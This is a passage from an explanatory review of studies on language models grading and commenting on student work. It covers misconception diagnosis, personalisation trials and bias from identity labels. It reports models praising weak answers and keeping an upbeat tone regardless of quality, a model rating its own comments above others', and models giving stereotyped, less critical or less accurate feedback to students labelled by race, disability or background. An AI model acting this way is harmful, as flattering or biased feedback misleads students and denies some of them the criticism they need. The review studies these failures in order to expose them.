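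The models' grades agreed fairly well with the teachers', with correlations of 0.79 to 0.82 and an average difference of 1.2 to 1.6 points. On average, Qwen's grades were 1.28 points higher than the teachers' and DeepSeek's were 0.55 lower, while Gemini's had almost no bias. All three models agreed best with the teachers on software testing. Agreement was weaker on how to design and connect the parts of a system, and on Spring Boot, a framework for web services, where Qwen's grades were 2.27 points too high on average.

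The comments differed much more than the grades.

| Share of comments containing | Teachers, all answers | Models, all answers | Teachers, answers graded 0–2 | Models, answers graded 0–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misconception | 15.0% | 4.8–7.4% | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| Praise | 63.7% | 78.1–87.1% | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| A suggestion | 15.8% | 74.6–92.0% | 3.3% | 60–77% |

Teachers pointed out misconceptions about twice as often on the weakest answers as on answers overall, but the models did not. Their comments mostly listed what an answer covered, what it left out and what the student could add.

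Suppose a student writes that a software container is a small virtual machine with its own operating system. A comment such as "You could mention that containers share the host's kernel" supplies a missing point, but the student can add it and still believe that every container runs a complete operating system. "You seem to think that each container has its own operating system" addresses that belief. But the teachers' comments hardly ever told the weakest students what to do next.

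The models also praised about half of the weakest answers. Some of this praise may have been fair, because an answer that earns 2 out of 10 gets something right. The tone of the comments is more worrying. Zhao, Jiao and Xu measured it with a program that scores words from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). For the weakest answers, the teachers' comments averaged −0.07 and the models' +0.17 to +0.26. The teachers' average rose to +0.45 for the best answers, while the models' tone changed little with the grade. A student who gets much the same friendly comment for a 1 as for an 8 can't tell from the tone how serious the problem is. This problem is separate from praise that varies with a student's stated identity, because the models knew nothing about the students.

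The size of the gap between teachers and models in diagnosing misconceptions is uncertain because the researchers classified the comments by keywords. Words such as "incorrect" counted as a sign of a misconception, so a teacher's comment that said only "this is incorrect" may have counted as a diagnosis, while the comment about the container's operating system might not have. The models' comments also had less room for a diagnosis, averaging 23 to 28 words compared with the teachers' 59.

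The data come from one university, one subject and one prompt, and the models are well behind the best of late 2026. The researchers did not test whether asking explicitly for misconceptions would have helped. The comparison is good evidence that cheap models with an ordinary grading prompt seldom identify what a student misunderstood, but it does not show that better models can't.

### Three scores that are nearly one

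The models in the JorGPT data also gave separate scores for coverage and accuracy, for reasoning, and for terminology. These scores mostly rose and fell together, with correlations from 0.82 to 0.99, so a teacher who sees 8 for terminology and 4 for reasoning may be wrong to conclude that the student knows the vocabulary but can't build an argument with it.

The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures this overlap. To calculate it for one score, an analyst predicts that score as well as possible from the other two. R² is the share of the score's variation that the prediction explains, and the factor is

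VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

The variance inflation factor is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in one score that the other scores explain. The factor is 1 if they explain none of it and 5, a common threshold for serious overlap, if they explain 80%. Qwen's coverage score had a factor of 44.6, which means the other two scores explain about 98% of its variation. The figures for DeepSeek's and Gemini's coverage scores are about 93% and 94%. Terminology was more independent, with the other scores explaining 71–86% of its variation.

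So much overlap can make a statistical analysis misleading. On its own, DeepSeek's terminology score had a correlation of 0.65 with the teachers' grades, but it got a slightly negative weight when Zhao, Jiao and Xu combined the three scores to predict those grades. The other two scores already contained most of the same information, so the weight reflected only the small part that remained. It does not mean that teachers penalised good terminology.

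The teachers gave a single grade, so nobody knows whether separate scores from them would have overlapped less. Students who cover a topic well often reason well about it too. Even so, a teacher shouldn't use Qwen's separate scores to decide which students need help with reasoning and which with content.

### Why the comments can still earn high ratings

Other studies have found that models' comments come close to expert quality. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared replies to pupils' mistakes in 296 mathematics dialogues. The replies came from expert tutors, seven models including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and, for some of the mistakes, novice tutors. Human annotators judged whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and made clear what to do next. On average, the larger models came close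 to the experts, and the novices did much worse.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback from OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, with feedback from nine teaching assistants. Students had explained in plain English what short pieces of Python code do, and the researchers scored comments on 90 of these explanations without knowing who or what had written each comment. A comment could earn up to two points each for acknowledging what was right, identifying a problem, guiding the student, not giving away the answer and sounding natural. o1 averaged 8.50 out of 10. The assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63, and only two of them beat o1. The model was also more consistent, with 79% of its comments scoring at least 8, compared with 62% of the assistants'.

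Neither set of criteria requires the comment to explain why the student made the mistake. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one student described a piece of code as "compute the average of the function". A comment earned full marks for identifying the problem by pointing out that the code averages the function's parameter (its input), not the function itself. It did not have to address whether the student had chosen the wrong word or did not understand the difference between a function and its input.

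A model can meet most of these criteria by comparing the student's answer with a correct one, so its feedback can be rated highly even when it diagnoses misunderstandings poorly. The same comparison can reveal missing content in a computer science answer. The prompts matter too. Chen and colleagues told o1 to point out significant errors and misunderstandings. Their rubric gave no points for acknowledgement when a comment contained undeserved praise, and they considered a comment unacceptable if it scored zero on any of the five criteria.

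The choice of judge can also inflate ratings. Using the same rubric, o1 rated its own comments higher, and the assistants' comments lower, than the researchers did.

In the mathematics dialogues, the models were less likely than expert tutors to ask students to explain their reasoning. One human tutor asked, "Why are you adding 10mph?" The answer to such a question can show whether a student misread the problem or misunderstands speed. Replies tended to get higher ratings when they pressed for reasoning and lower ratings when they were more polite. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun used software to estimate both features, so these relationships are only approximate.

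### Tests of diagnosis with newer models

In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 to diagnose real students' difficulties in 100 dialogue extracts from Third Space Learning, an online mathematics tutoring company. For each extract, the models chose one of five causes: uncertainty, using information from another problem, choosing the wrong operation, a conceptual gap (such as believing that 0 × n = n) or a procedural slip. They could also choose "not applicable" if there was too little evidence.

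Two researchers independently labelled the same extracts. They disagreed on 29 and settled these by discussion. Their agreement before the discussion, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.59. The models' agreement with the final labels was between 0.52 and 0.60. Each researcher's agreement with the final labels was probably higher than 0.59, because those labels include the 71 on which both researchers had agreed from the start, so the similar scores don't show that the models diagnosed as well as the researchers.

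As with the essay marks, the models agreed with one another much more, at 0.76 to 0.78, so a second model would offer limited protection against a wrong diagnosis. Gemini 3.6 Flash with maximum reasoning reached 0.59, no better than Gemini 3.5 Flash at its default setting.

The models often found a conceptual gap where there was none. They recognised only 22% of slips and labelled 61% as conceptual gaps, though these percentages are very rough because the sample contained just six slips. This error matters because a student who made an arithmetic slip would get an explanation of a concept they already understood.

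The wording of a prompt can encourage a model to report a misconception that the student does not have. Asking "What misconception does this student have?" implies that there is one. Lucy and colleagues found that models often accept such assumptions about handwritten work. When asked how many dots a pupil had drawn in an array, one model answered as if there were an array, although the pupil had not drawn one. A better prompt would allow the answers "probably a slip" and "not enough evidence", and have the model suggest a question for the student when there is not enough evidence.

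Skill at solving problems can also make it harder for a model to diagnose a mistake. To test a possible diagnosis, a model has to follow the student's mistaken reasoning and see whether it leads to the student's answer. Ikram and colleagues gave models a student's incorrect working without the final answer and told them to continue it without correcting anything. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer in only 22% of cases and the correct answer in 70%. After training on this task, a much smaller Llama model reached the student's answer in 70% of cases.

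In one problem, Julia has a packet of spoons, gets 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The packet held 10 spoons, but the student answered 4. A student who subtracts both 5 and 3 from 12 would get 4. In its explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 instead solved the problem correctly to get 10, then subtracted 6 without a sensible reason to reach 4, so it did not describe a plausible misunderstanding.

Training a model on errors can help it diagnose misconceptions. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, trained models on artificial examples that linked misconceptions to the wrong answers they would produce. The models became better at inferring the misconception behind a wrong answer. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, used one trained model to propose misconceptions, matched the proposals to the dialogue, and used another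 trained model to rank the best candidates. These trained models could outperform larger commercial ones.

### Whether a correct diagnosis improves the help

Detecting an error and naming its cause seem to be separate skills. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave five small models a list of 55 algebra misconceptions and asked which one matched a student's error. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, was right 54.5% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Mistral 7B was the best of the five at detecting mistakes in a set that included correct work, but the worst at naming misconceptions, with at most 25.5% right.

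The researchers then tested whether a correct diagnosis made these models better tutors. GPT-5-mini played a student with a known misconception, talked to the tutor and then attempted a new problem. It succeeded in 76.6% of cases when the tutor had the correct diagnosis, in 80.8% when the tutor had a deliberately wrong one and in 78.5% when the tutor had none. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

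One possible explanation is that the tutors ignored the diagnosis. Another is that the simulated student recovered after any reasonable help, even if it didn't address the supposed misconception. The wrong diagnoses may also have been less harmful because they were of the same broad type as the correct ones, such as one procedural misconception in place of another. The experiment gives developers a good reason to check whether their tutor uses a diagnosis at all. But it provides little evidence about real students, who may not give up a belief as easily as GPT-5-mini does when simulating a student.

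## Fitting feedback to the individual learner

Two students who share a misconception about brackets may need different comments. One may have started algebra last week, while the other has been solving equations for two years. They may also differ in age, interests and personality. A developer has to decide which of these differences should change the comment and how the software will get this information.

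### Differences that matter for learning

The evidence best supports fitting feedback to a learner's prior knowledge. Beginners learn well from worked solutions and step-by-step guidance, because without them they use up their attention working out what to do next. More advanced students already have a method, so detailed guidance takes effort away from the problem by making them read what they know and reconcile it with their own way of working. Guidance that helps novices can therefore hinder advanced students, a pattern psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. For example, a four-line explanation of how to expand 3(x + 2) suits a beginner but not a student who knows the rule and made a slip.

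Students' prior knowledge also affects how much they gain from a chatbot that doesn't adapt to it. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) compared people who learned programming with and without a chatbot. Among learners who had scored below the median on a prior test, those with the chatbot understood the material less well, but learners above the median showed no such loss. The chatbot was an early version of ChatGPT, and results since then vary. A November 2026 review of trials by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University describes lessons with Google's Gemini in Sierra Leone that helped stronger mathematics pupils more, and an American trial in which undergraduates gained from ChatGPT regardless of prior knowledge. Developers can't assume that unadapted help will benefit the students who know least.

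Well-designed experiments have rarely supported the popular idea that teaching should match students' learning styles, with pictures for some and text or speech for others. Students do have preferences, but matching makes sense only if each group learns more from its own format. Suppose "visual" learners score 75 after a lesson with diagrams and 65 after one with text, while "verbal" learners score 72 and 64. Both groups learn more from diagrams, so everyone should get them. A language model will still write a comment "for a visual learner" if a teacher asks for one, and the result may look thoughtfully personal. The topic is a better guide to format, so any student who asks about the slope of a line should get a graph.

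### Where a system gets its information about the learner

A profile in the prompt, such as "age 13, beginner in algebra", is the easiest source of information about a learner. It takes seconds to write, but students misjudge their own level, and the profile goes out of date as they learn.

The conversation so far is more current because it contains the explanation the student has just read and the student's reply to it. However, a right answer after three hints is weak evidence of what the student can do alone.

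A student's past work shows how they have done over time, provided they did it without help. But models are not very reliable at diagnosing even a single error, let alone a pattern across many exercises.

Intelligent tutoring systems calculate the pattern instead. In a common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, the software stores the probability p that the student has learned the skill. It also assumes a slip rate s, for students who know the skill but answer wrongly, and a guess rate g, for students who don't know it but answer correctly. After a correct answer, the new probability is

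p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

If a student has p = 0.4, a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, a correct answer raises p to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. A wrong answer lowers it to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08. The software then raises p to allow for the chance that the student learned the skill from the exercise itself. If that chance is 15%, the two figures become 0.79 and 0.22. The method requires somebody to label every exercise with the skill it practises, which is easy for exercises on brackets and hard for essays.

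A chatbot with none of this information responds to a student's tenth identical error as if it were the first. It may repeat an explanation that has already failed, and it has little basis for telling a slip from a misconception or noticing that a student has improved. Users seem to notice these limits. Participants in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) found an AI assistant effective for immediate help with a task but less effective at following their individual learning. They also rated it more useful for the assignment than for the later exam.

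### Comments that fit one student's work

A model can write feedback specific to one answer without any information about the learner. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested this on 442 handwritten answers to a trigonometry question from a Belgian entrance exam for engineering students. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded each answer against a list of criteria and wrote a paragraph of feedback. The same model then received a picture of each answer and five of these paragraphs, one written for that answer and four for other candidates, and ranked them by fit. It put the right paragraph first for 89.6% of the answers, against 20% for guessing. With only two paragraphs to choose from, it was right for 95.9%. Most mistakes involved nearly complete solutions that were almost identical, for which similar comments are appropriate.

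This is good evidence that the comments were not generic, which is a common worry about automatic feedback. But the test is fairly easy to pass. The mark scheme for the question had five criteria, each met or not met, which allows up to 32 combinations, so a bare list of the criteria a candidate had met might pass the test for many answers. The test could also miss some errors because the same model wrote and matched the comments. If the model reads a 4 as a 9 both times, its false comment will seem to fit the picture. Schaus and Ronval treat specificity as necessary for useful feedback and leave usefulness itself to later research.

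### Plain comments against elaborate ones

A developer can also vary the style of a comment while keeping it tied to the student's answer. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared six designs with 321 students aged 15 and 16 at selective Japanese high schools. The students answered seven multiple-choice biology questions as holiday homework. GPT-5 wrote comments in advance for all 37 answer options in each design.

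The plain design told students whether they were right and explained the gap in their reasoning without giving the answer. The other five designs each added something:

- brackets around important keywords
- concrete revision steps and checklists
- knowledge beyond the lesson
- every logical step needed to reach the answer
- praise and encouragement

The software assigned one design at random to each question. After a wrong answer, the student read the comment, rated it and tried again.

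Plain comments did best, with 64.2% of students getting the question right on their next attempt, compared with 46.9% for the weakest design. Comments with keywords came second and did not differ clearly from the plain ones. Checklists, extra knowledge and praise did significantly worse. More than half of the comments in the praise design gave no concrete guidance on what to revise, apparently because encouragement had replaced it, so the result doesn't show that praise itself is harmful.

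Students' ratings would have been a poor guide to these results, because students liked the comments with checklists even though those comments led to fewer correct revisions. The researchers excluded from the analysis 29 of the 222 comments that indirectly gave the answer away. Most of these came from the designs with checklists or with every logical step, where the amount of detail narrowed down the options.

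Furuhashi and colleagues also gave the students a personality questionnaire and sorted them into three groups, which they called social, reserved and adaptable. The groups rated the feedback somewhat differently, and the reserved students rated comments with praise or extra knowledge especially low for clarity. But keywords were popular in all three groups, and praise was generally unpopular. The researchers warn against concluding that a personality profile calls for a particular design. They compared only the groups' ratings, not how well each group revised, so, as with learning styles, there is no evidence here that students do better when feedback matches their personality.

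The experiment measured only an immediate second attempt, so it may have missed a later benefit from the extra knowledge. It also did not take prior knowledge into account. Expertise reversal would predict that beginners gain more from seeing every logical step and advanced students more from the plain comment, but an average over all students can't show that difference.

### What a teacher changes from draft to draft

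Writing teachers change the subject of their comments as an essay develops. To measure whether models do the same, Almousa and colleagues built a dataset called FEEDTYPE from 1,966 paragraphs by students in three university writing courses: composition, composition for learners of English, and fiction. Each paragraph had one comment from a teacher, and six models commented on the same paragraphs. The researchers tried a plain prompt, one that defined the possible types of comment, and one that added examples of each type. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort all the comments into seven types, including praise, mistakes and requests for more detail. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

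The first comparison concerns the overall mix of types. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two mixes are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no type in common. The calculation averages the two mixes and then measures how far each lies from the average:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p is the share of one comment type in the teachers' mix, q is its share in the model's mix, m is the average of p and q, and each sum runs over all the types.

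Suppose there are only two types of comment, praise and correction. Half of a teacher's comments are praise, but only 10% of a model's are. The average mix is 30% praise and 70% correction. The teacher's sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.7), or about 0.126. The model's sum is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7), or about 0.168. The divergence is the average of the two sums, about 0.147.

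With the plain prompt, the real scores ranged from 0.134 for LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, to 0.270 for Mistral 7B. So even the closest model differed from the teachers nearly as much as the two mixes in the example differed from each other. Adding either definitions or examples to the prompt moved every model except Mistral 7B further from the teachers.

However, a low divergence between the teacher's mix of feedback and the model's would not prove that the model adapts to individuals. If the teacher praises Ana's paragraph and corrects Ben's, and the model does the reverse, the divergence is 0 because both gave half praise and half correction.

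Changes between drafts are more informative. The table covers two composition classes taught by the same instructor. It shows the share of comments of each main type on the first draft, the revision and the final draft, for the instructor and for Mistral 24B, the model whose shares changed for the most types.

| Focus of the comment | Instructor | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements | 29% → 17% → 7% | 2% → 10% → 5% |
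| More detail | 24% → 8% → 1% | 11% → 34% → 14% |
| Unclear passages | 8% → 13% → 3% | 47% → 30% → 42% |
| Mistakes | 11% → 24% → 3% | 40% → 25% → 38% |
| Praise | 27% → 38% → 85% | 0% → 0% → 0% |

Almousa and colleagues counted the types of feedback whose share changed significantly at both steps. All five types in the table did so for the instructor, and three did for Mistral 24B: requests for more detail, comments on unclear passages and comments on mistakes. This count makes the model look much more like the instructor than it was, because it ignores the direction of each change. Of the model's six shifts in those three types, five went the opposite way from the instructor's. When students revised, for example, the instructor asked for more detail less often and pointed out mistakes more often, while the model did the reverse.

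The instructor also gave a larger share of praise to students with higher grades (42% of their comments, compared with 27% for students with lower grades) and a smaller share of comments on the task requirements (18% compared with 30%). Four of the six models treated the two groups differently in one type of comment each, and the other two showed no differences. Because several types were tested for each model, a single difference could easily be due to chance.

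One instructor's habits are not a standard for all teaching. Only the first draft was compulsory, and the number of essays fell from 87 first drafts to 42 revisions and 23 final drafts, so some of the changes in the instructor's feedback may reflect which students chose to revise. The researchers also did not test whether the instructor's mix of comments led to better writing. When 85% of the comments on a final draft are praise, a student who still has something to learn might want more guidance.

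Models newer than these six may adapt better, but the recent results for Gemini 3.8 Flash measure how well feedback fits the answer, not the learner. FEEDTYPE always included the draft number and earlier comments, so a change in feedback between drafts could be a response to them or just to the different text. A better test would have a current model comment on the same paragraph twice, once with the draft number, earlier comments and past work in the prompt and once without them. If the comments stay the same, the learner information has no effect, and if they change, teachers can judge whether the changes are sensible.

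### Choosing the next exercise

Software can also use data about a student to choose the next exercise. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which gave hints and explained error messages but was meant to withhold the answer until a student had made a real effort. The researchers randomly assigned some students to practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the rest, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

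The algorithm estimated three things for each student in each module: the starting level, the highest level the student could reach with practice, and the speed of improvement. Ordinary Bayesian knowledge tracing, based on right and wrong first attempts, would hardly ever have detected learning here, since a student's first attempt at a program usually fails, often because of a typing error. A language model supplied some of the evidence by estimating how many serious attempts a student had made, so that changing the spacing in a line of code did not count as progress. It also rated the student's chats, scoring requests for an explanation higher than requests for the answer. After each problem, the algorithm updated its estimates, simulated many possible sequences of easier and harder problems, and gave the student the first problem from the most promising sequence.

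The analysis covered 770 of the programme's 1,047 students. The researchers excluded dropouts, students flagged for cheating and some whose programme was not comparable. On a written exam without digital devices, the students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.28, so the true effect could be very small or almost twice as large as the estimate. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling. This assumes that a school year adds 0.20–0.30 SD, a rate that comes from other tests and learners and means little for an exam on one short course.

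Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who described their Python skills as intermediate or proficient gained almost nothing (0.008 SD). This is what we would expect if a fixed order suits the average student but leaves behind those who start with less skill. Both estimates are imprecise, though, and chance could explain much of the gap.

The two groups completed almost the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive order spent more time on the platform, made more attempts and had more productive chats with the chatbot both groups used. In the researchers' statistical analysis, this extra engagement accounts for nearly all of the gain. That explanation is plausible but not certain, because the researchers did not assign engagement at random, and students who persist may differ in other ways.

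The trial is strong evidence for adapting practice but much weaker evidence for personalised comments, because both groups used a chatbot with the same instructions. It also compared the complete algorithm with a fixed order rather than a simpler adaptive algorithm, so only the researchers' simulations address how much the language model's evidence contributed.

### Individual messages in an online course

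A much larger trial in Türkiye did vary what students read. *Enhancing Learning Outcomes within a Large-Scale Online Learning System through AI-Powered Feedback* (Ozturk, Schmucker and Mitchell, 2025) describes the system behind it, in which a language model turns data on a student's course platform activity, use of the materials, results and demographics into a personal message. The trial, published by Ozturk and other colleagues in 2026, covered 28,833 undergraduates taking an online economics course. Some got messages from GPT-4o throughout the semester, with feedback on their performance, encouragement and study advice, and the others had the standard course materials.

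According to Walker and colleagues, the messages modestly raised midterm scores and led more students to sit the final exam. They had no significant effect on final exam scores or on how many students sat the midterm. The higher turnout at the final makes its scores hard to interpret. If the messages persuaded some weaker students to sit the exam, those students would lower the average and could hide a gain among the rest.

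In *Who Responds and When?* (2026), 9,875 students in the group due to get the messages completed at least one assessment, but only 39.9% of them viewed any of the messages. An average over the whole group will therefore understate any benefit to those who read them. Among the students who engaged with the messages, the top third by performance used them considerably more than the rest. Better students may be keener to read feedback, but personal messages do not guarantee that the students who most need support will open them.

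The bigger difficulty is that the comparison group got no extra messages, so a reminder with the same text for everyone might have worked just as well. Walker and colleagues point out a similar problem in a trial of Learn Your Way, a platform that adapts textbook material to the student. The 58 American high school students in that trial remembered more with the platform than with a digital textbook, both immediately and several days later. But the platform also added quizzes, feedback and study guidance, and the trial did not test these separately.

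### How much personalisation the evidence supports

A school can reasonably expect a current model to write comments that fit each student's answer, which is already useful in a class of thirty. However, plain information about the error seems to improve the student's next attempt more than added praise or checklists do.

Adapting to a student's knowledge over time is sound in principle, but only one good trial supports it, and that trial adapted exercises. For now, the safest use of a learner record is to choose what a student practises next, especially with beginners. The Turkish messages drew on both past performance and personal characteristics, so their modest effects can't be attributed to either one alone.

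Adapting feedback to personality or learning style has no comparable support. A teacher who collects such information from children takes on a privacy risk for no demonstrated benefit. Language and disability are different because they can determine whether a student can use a comment at all.

A fairly cheap trial could settle much of this. One model would write comments for every student, with the student's own record in the prompt for half of them and a classmate's record for the other half. The comments would look equally personal in both groups, and an unaided test a few weeks later would show whether using the student's own record made any difference.

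## Second-language learners, students with disabilities and other groups

Language models can translate a comment, shorten it or pass it to software that reads it aloud, which could help students who have trouble reading it. But if a model has information that a student is learning English or has a disability, it may change what it praises and criticises, even when the work is the same.

### What these students could gain

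A student may be able to do the algebra but not know the word "expand". A teacher who speaks only English can use easier words. A model can also explain the step in the student's home language and then give the English term, so that the student can follow the next lesson. Speech can help students who have difficulty reading or writing. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) describes how speech recognition lets students with learning disorders or autism answer orally. It also argues that AI tools suit students with disabilities less well than they suit other students.

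A chatbot can explain the same step five times without holding up the class, and classmates need not know. In the older research, feedback had larger effects when it posed little threat to self-esteem, so this privacy could help students who are embarrassed to ask. But a student who describes a disability to get suitable help also gives that information to the company that runs the chatbot.

Surveys suggest that many students with disabilities find chatbots useful. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports that students with ADHD, dyslexia, dyspraxia and autism commonly used ChatGPT when they had trouble concentrating or organising their thoughts. Students with visual and hearing impairments often used AI to help them read and write. One dyslexic student wondered how much spelling was still worth learning if software could correct it. These surveys do not show whether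 the students learned more.

Evidence on the quality of feedback for second-language writers is mixed. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that models assessed graduate students' literature reviews reasonably well and fairly reliably. But *FEANEL* (2025) cites evaluations in which models gave language learners generic comments or corrected mistakes that were not there.

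### Nine history pupils in England

The most encouraging result for disadvantaged pupils comes from *Using generative artificial intelligence to enhance the performance of disadvantaged students* (Brunton, Rhazzafe and colleagues, 2025), a study of only nine pupils. They were low-scoring history pupils, about 15 years old, at an English secondary school. Six had special educational needs, six qualified for the pupil premium (extra funding, mainly for children from low-income families) and five spoke English as an additional language.

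Over six weeks in autumn 2023, the pupils wrote four extra essays about Germany between the wars. GPT-3.5 graded and commented on each essay using the mark scheme, and the pupils used the comments to improve their work. The table compares average grades in two mock exams, where 9 is the highest grade.

| Pupils | July | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with AI feedback | 1.3 | 4.8 | +3.5 |
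| 25 others with the pupil premium or special needs | 2.6 | 2.7 | +0.1 |
| 67 remaining pupils | 3.4 | 4.4 | +1.0 |

The improvement is large, but the design can't show that the AI feedback caused it. The nine pupils wrote four more essays than the others, and that practice could raise grades even without comments. The researchers also chose the nine because they were underperforming. Four were ungraded in July, and pupils who do exceptionally badly in one exam often do better in the next.

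The July exam followed a failed first attempt with the same nine pupils. They could get AI feedback then too, but they left a quarter of the assignments undone and did most of the rest the day before the deadline. Before the second attempt, the researchers discussed the poor results with the pupils and gave their parents a detailed presentation. This suggests that support from adults mattered at least as much as the software. One pupil credited "being in a routine", and another said the comments had filled gaps after a missed lesson.

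The study shows that struggling pupils can use such feedback when adults support them, and it justifies a larger trial. In that trial, two randomly chosen groups should write the same extra essays and get the same encouragement, but only one group should get AI comments. Brunton and colleagues worry that the language of the comments may be too difficult for some pupils, and they plan to work on vocabulary next.

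### The same essay with a different label

GPT-3.5 received the nine pupils' essays without names. A teacher who wants more personal comments might add a description of the student. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested the effect of doing this in *Marked Pedagogies*, using 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14. Half were letters about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B each commented on every essay.

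In the basic prompt, the researchers told the model to act as a middle-school English teacher and write the comments that would best address the student's needs. They then added one sentence, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino", and left the essay unchanged. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian labels with a White label, female with male, unmotivated with motivated, and low achievement with high achievement. For English learners and students with a learning disability, they used the prompt with no label as the comparison.

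To find out which words a label made more common, Tan and colleagues calculated a score for each word. In simplified form, it is

z = ln{[a/(n − a)] / [b/(m − b)]} / √(1/a + 1/b)

Here a is the number of times the word appears among the n words of feedback with the label, and b is the number of times it appears among the m words of comparison feedback. Suppose "grammar" appears 300 times in 100,000 words with the label and 150 times in 100,000 words without it. The word's odds double, and z is about 6.9. If the counts were 4 and 2, the odds would still double, but z would be only 0.8, because such small counts could easily differ by chance. The researchers kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. Their full method also adjusts for rare words.

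For each label, they selected the 20 most distinctive words shared by more than one model. The last column of the table shows the share of the feedback these words made up, first without any label and then with it. The calculation excludes very common words and words about the essay topic.

| Label | Some words that became more common | Some words that became rarer | Share of the 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
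| Low achievement | should, spelling, avoid | potential, compelling, exploring | 10.6% → 13.0% |
| English learner | vocabulary, verb, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning | 4.9% → 8.7% |
| Learning disability | great, easier, shorter | analysis, reasoning, argument | 3.3% → 6.6% |
| Black | excellent, powerful, systemic | evidence, unclear, correct | 1.0% → 2.9% |
| Hispanic | cultural, family, English | evidence, claim, reasoning | 1.7% → 3.7% |
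| Asian | culture, respect, polished | evidence, vague, confusing | 2.4% → 3.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, feel | example, data, contradict | 6.1% → 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, interesting | clarity, structure, nuanced | 5.8% → 10.1% |

Language models gave more praise and less constructive criticism to students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled than to students without these labels. Some comments were openly stereotyped. GPT-4o told a student labelled Asian to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". GPT-3.5 told a student labelled female that community service could benefit "girls like us".

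Some increase in the last column was inevitable, because Tan and colleagues chose the 20 words for being more common with the label, then counted them in the same feedback. The distinctive words for race and gender depended on the assignment, with an overlap of only 24–38% between the two essay topics, compared with 63–72% for the other labels. When the prompt gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

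All four models are old, and no students read the comments. The experiment is strong evidence that a label alone can change a model's feedback, but it doesn't show how much this happens with the best models of late 2026 or how it affects learning.

### Missing criticism and unnecessary correction

Withholding criticism deprives students of help they need. If a student's letter about community service gives no evidence for its main claim, and the feedback says only that the personal story is powerful, the student will probably leave the claim unsupported. Teachers can withhold criticism too. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which teachers praised minority students too much, or avoided criticising them for fear of seeming racist.

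Unnecessary correction may lead a student with a weak argument to spend the revision on punctuation, or make a student who writes good English doubt their ability. When an essay was labelled as an English learner's, the models explained rules of English at length and said less about evidence and reasoning. The Hispanic label had a similar effect, although being Hispanic doesn't indicate how well a student writes English. The essays contained real spelling and grammar mistakes, and the researchers counted words rather than checking each correction, so the number of false corrections is unknown. But since the essays were identical, the extra attention to language came from the label.

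A teacher can catch a false correction by comparing it with the essay, but missing criticism is harder to notice because everything in the comment may be true. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* that teachers accepted 78% of feedback drafts without editing them.

Labels can also affect how difficult an explanation is. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave four models invented profiles of Indian and American students and asked for explanations of mathematics and science problems. The explanations for the most and least privileged profiles differed by up to 2.55 school grades in reading level. Income made a significant difference in every model, and disability usually led to simpler explanations. The reading-level formulas measure features such as sentence and word length,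 so a lower grade could mean a clearer explanation. However, the models also had to choose a suitable solved problem from five levels of difficulty, and a lower level in that task means easier mathematics.

The effect on marks is less clear. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 tended to give identical writing lower scores when the prompt mentioned a low-income background or an underperforming school. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, shows one case in which ChatGPT scored a third-grader's text 1 out of 2 with the label "White" and 0 with the label "Black". A single pair of replies proves little because the score might have changed on a second attempt even with the same label. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that older models gave less accurate answers to users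 described as less educated or less proficient in English, and the least accurate answers to those described as both.

### Experiments on gender

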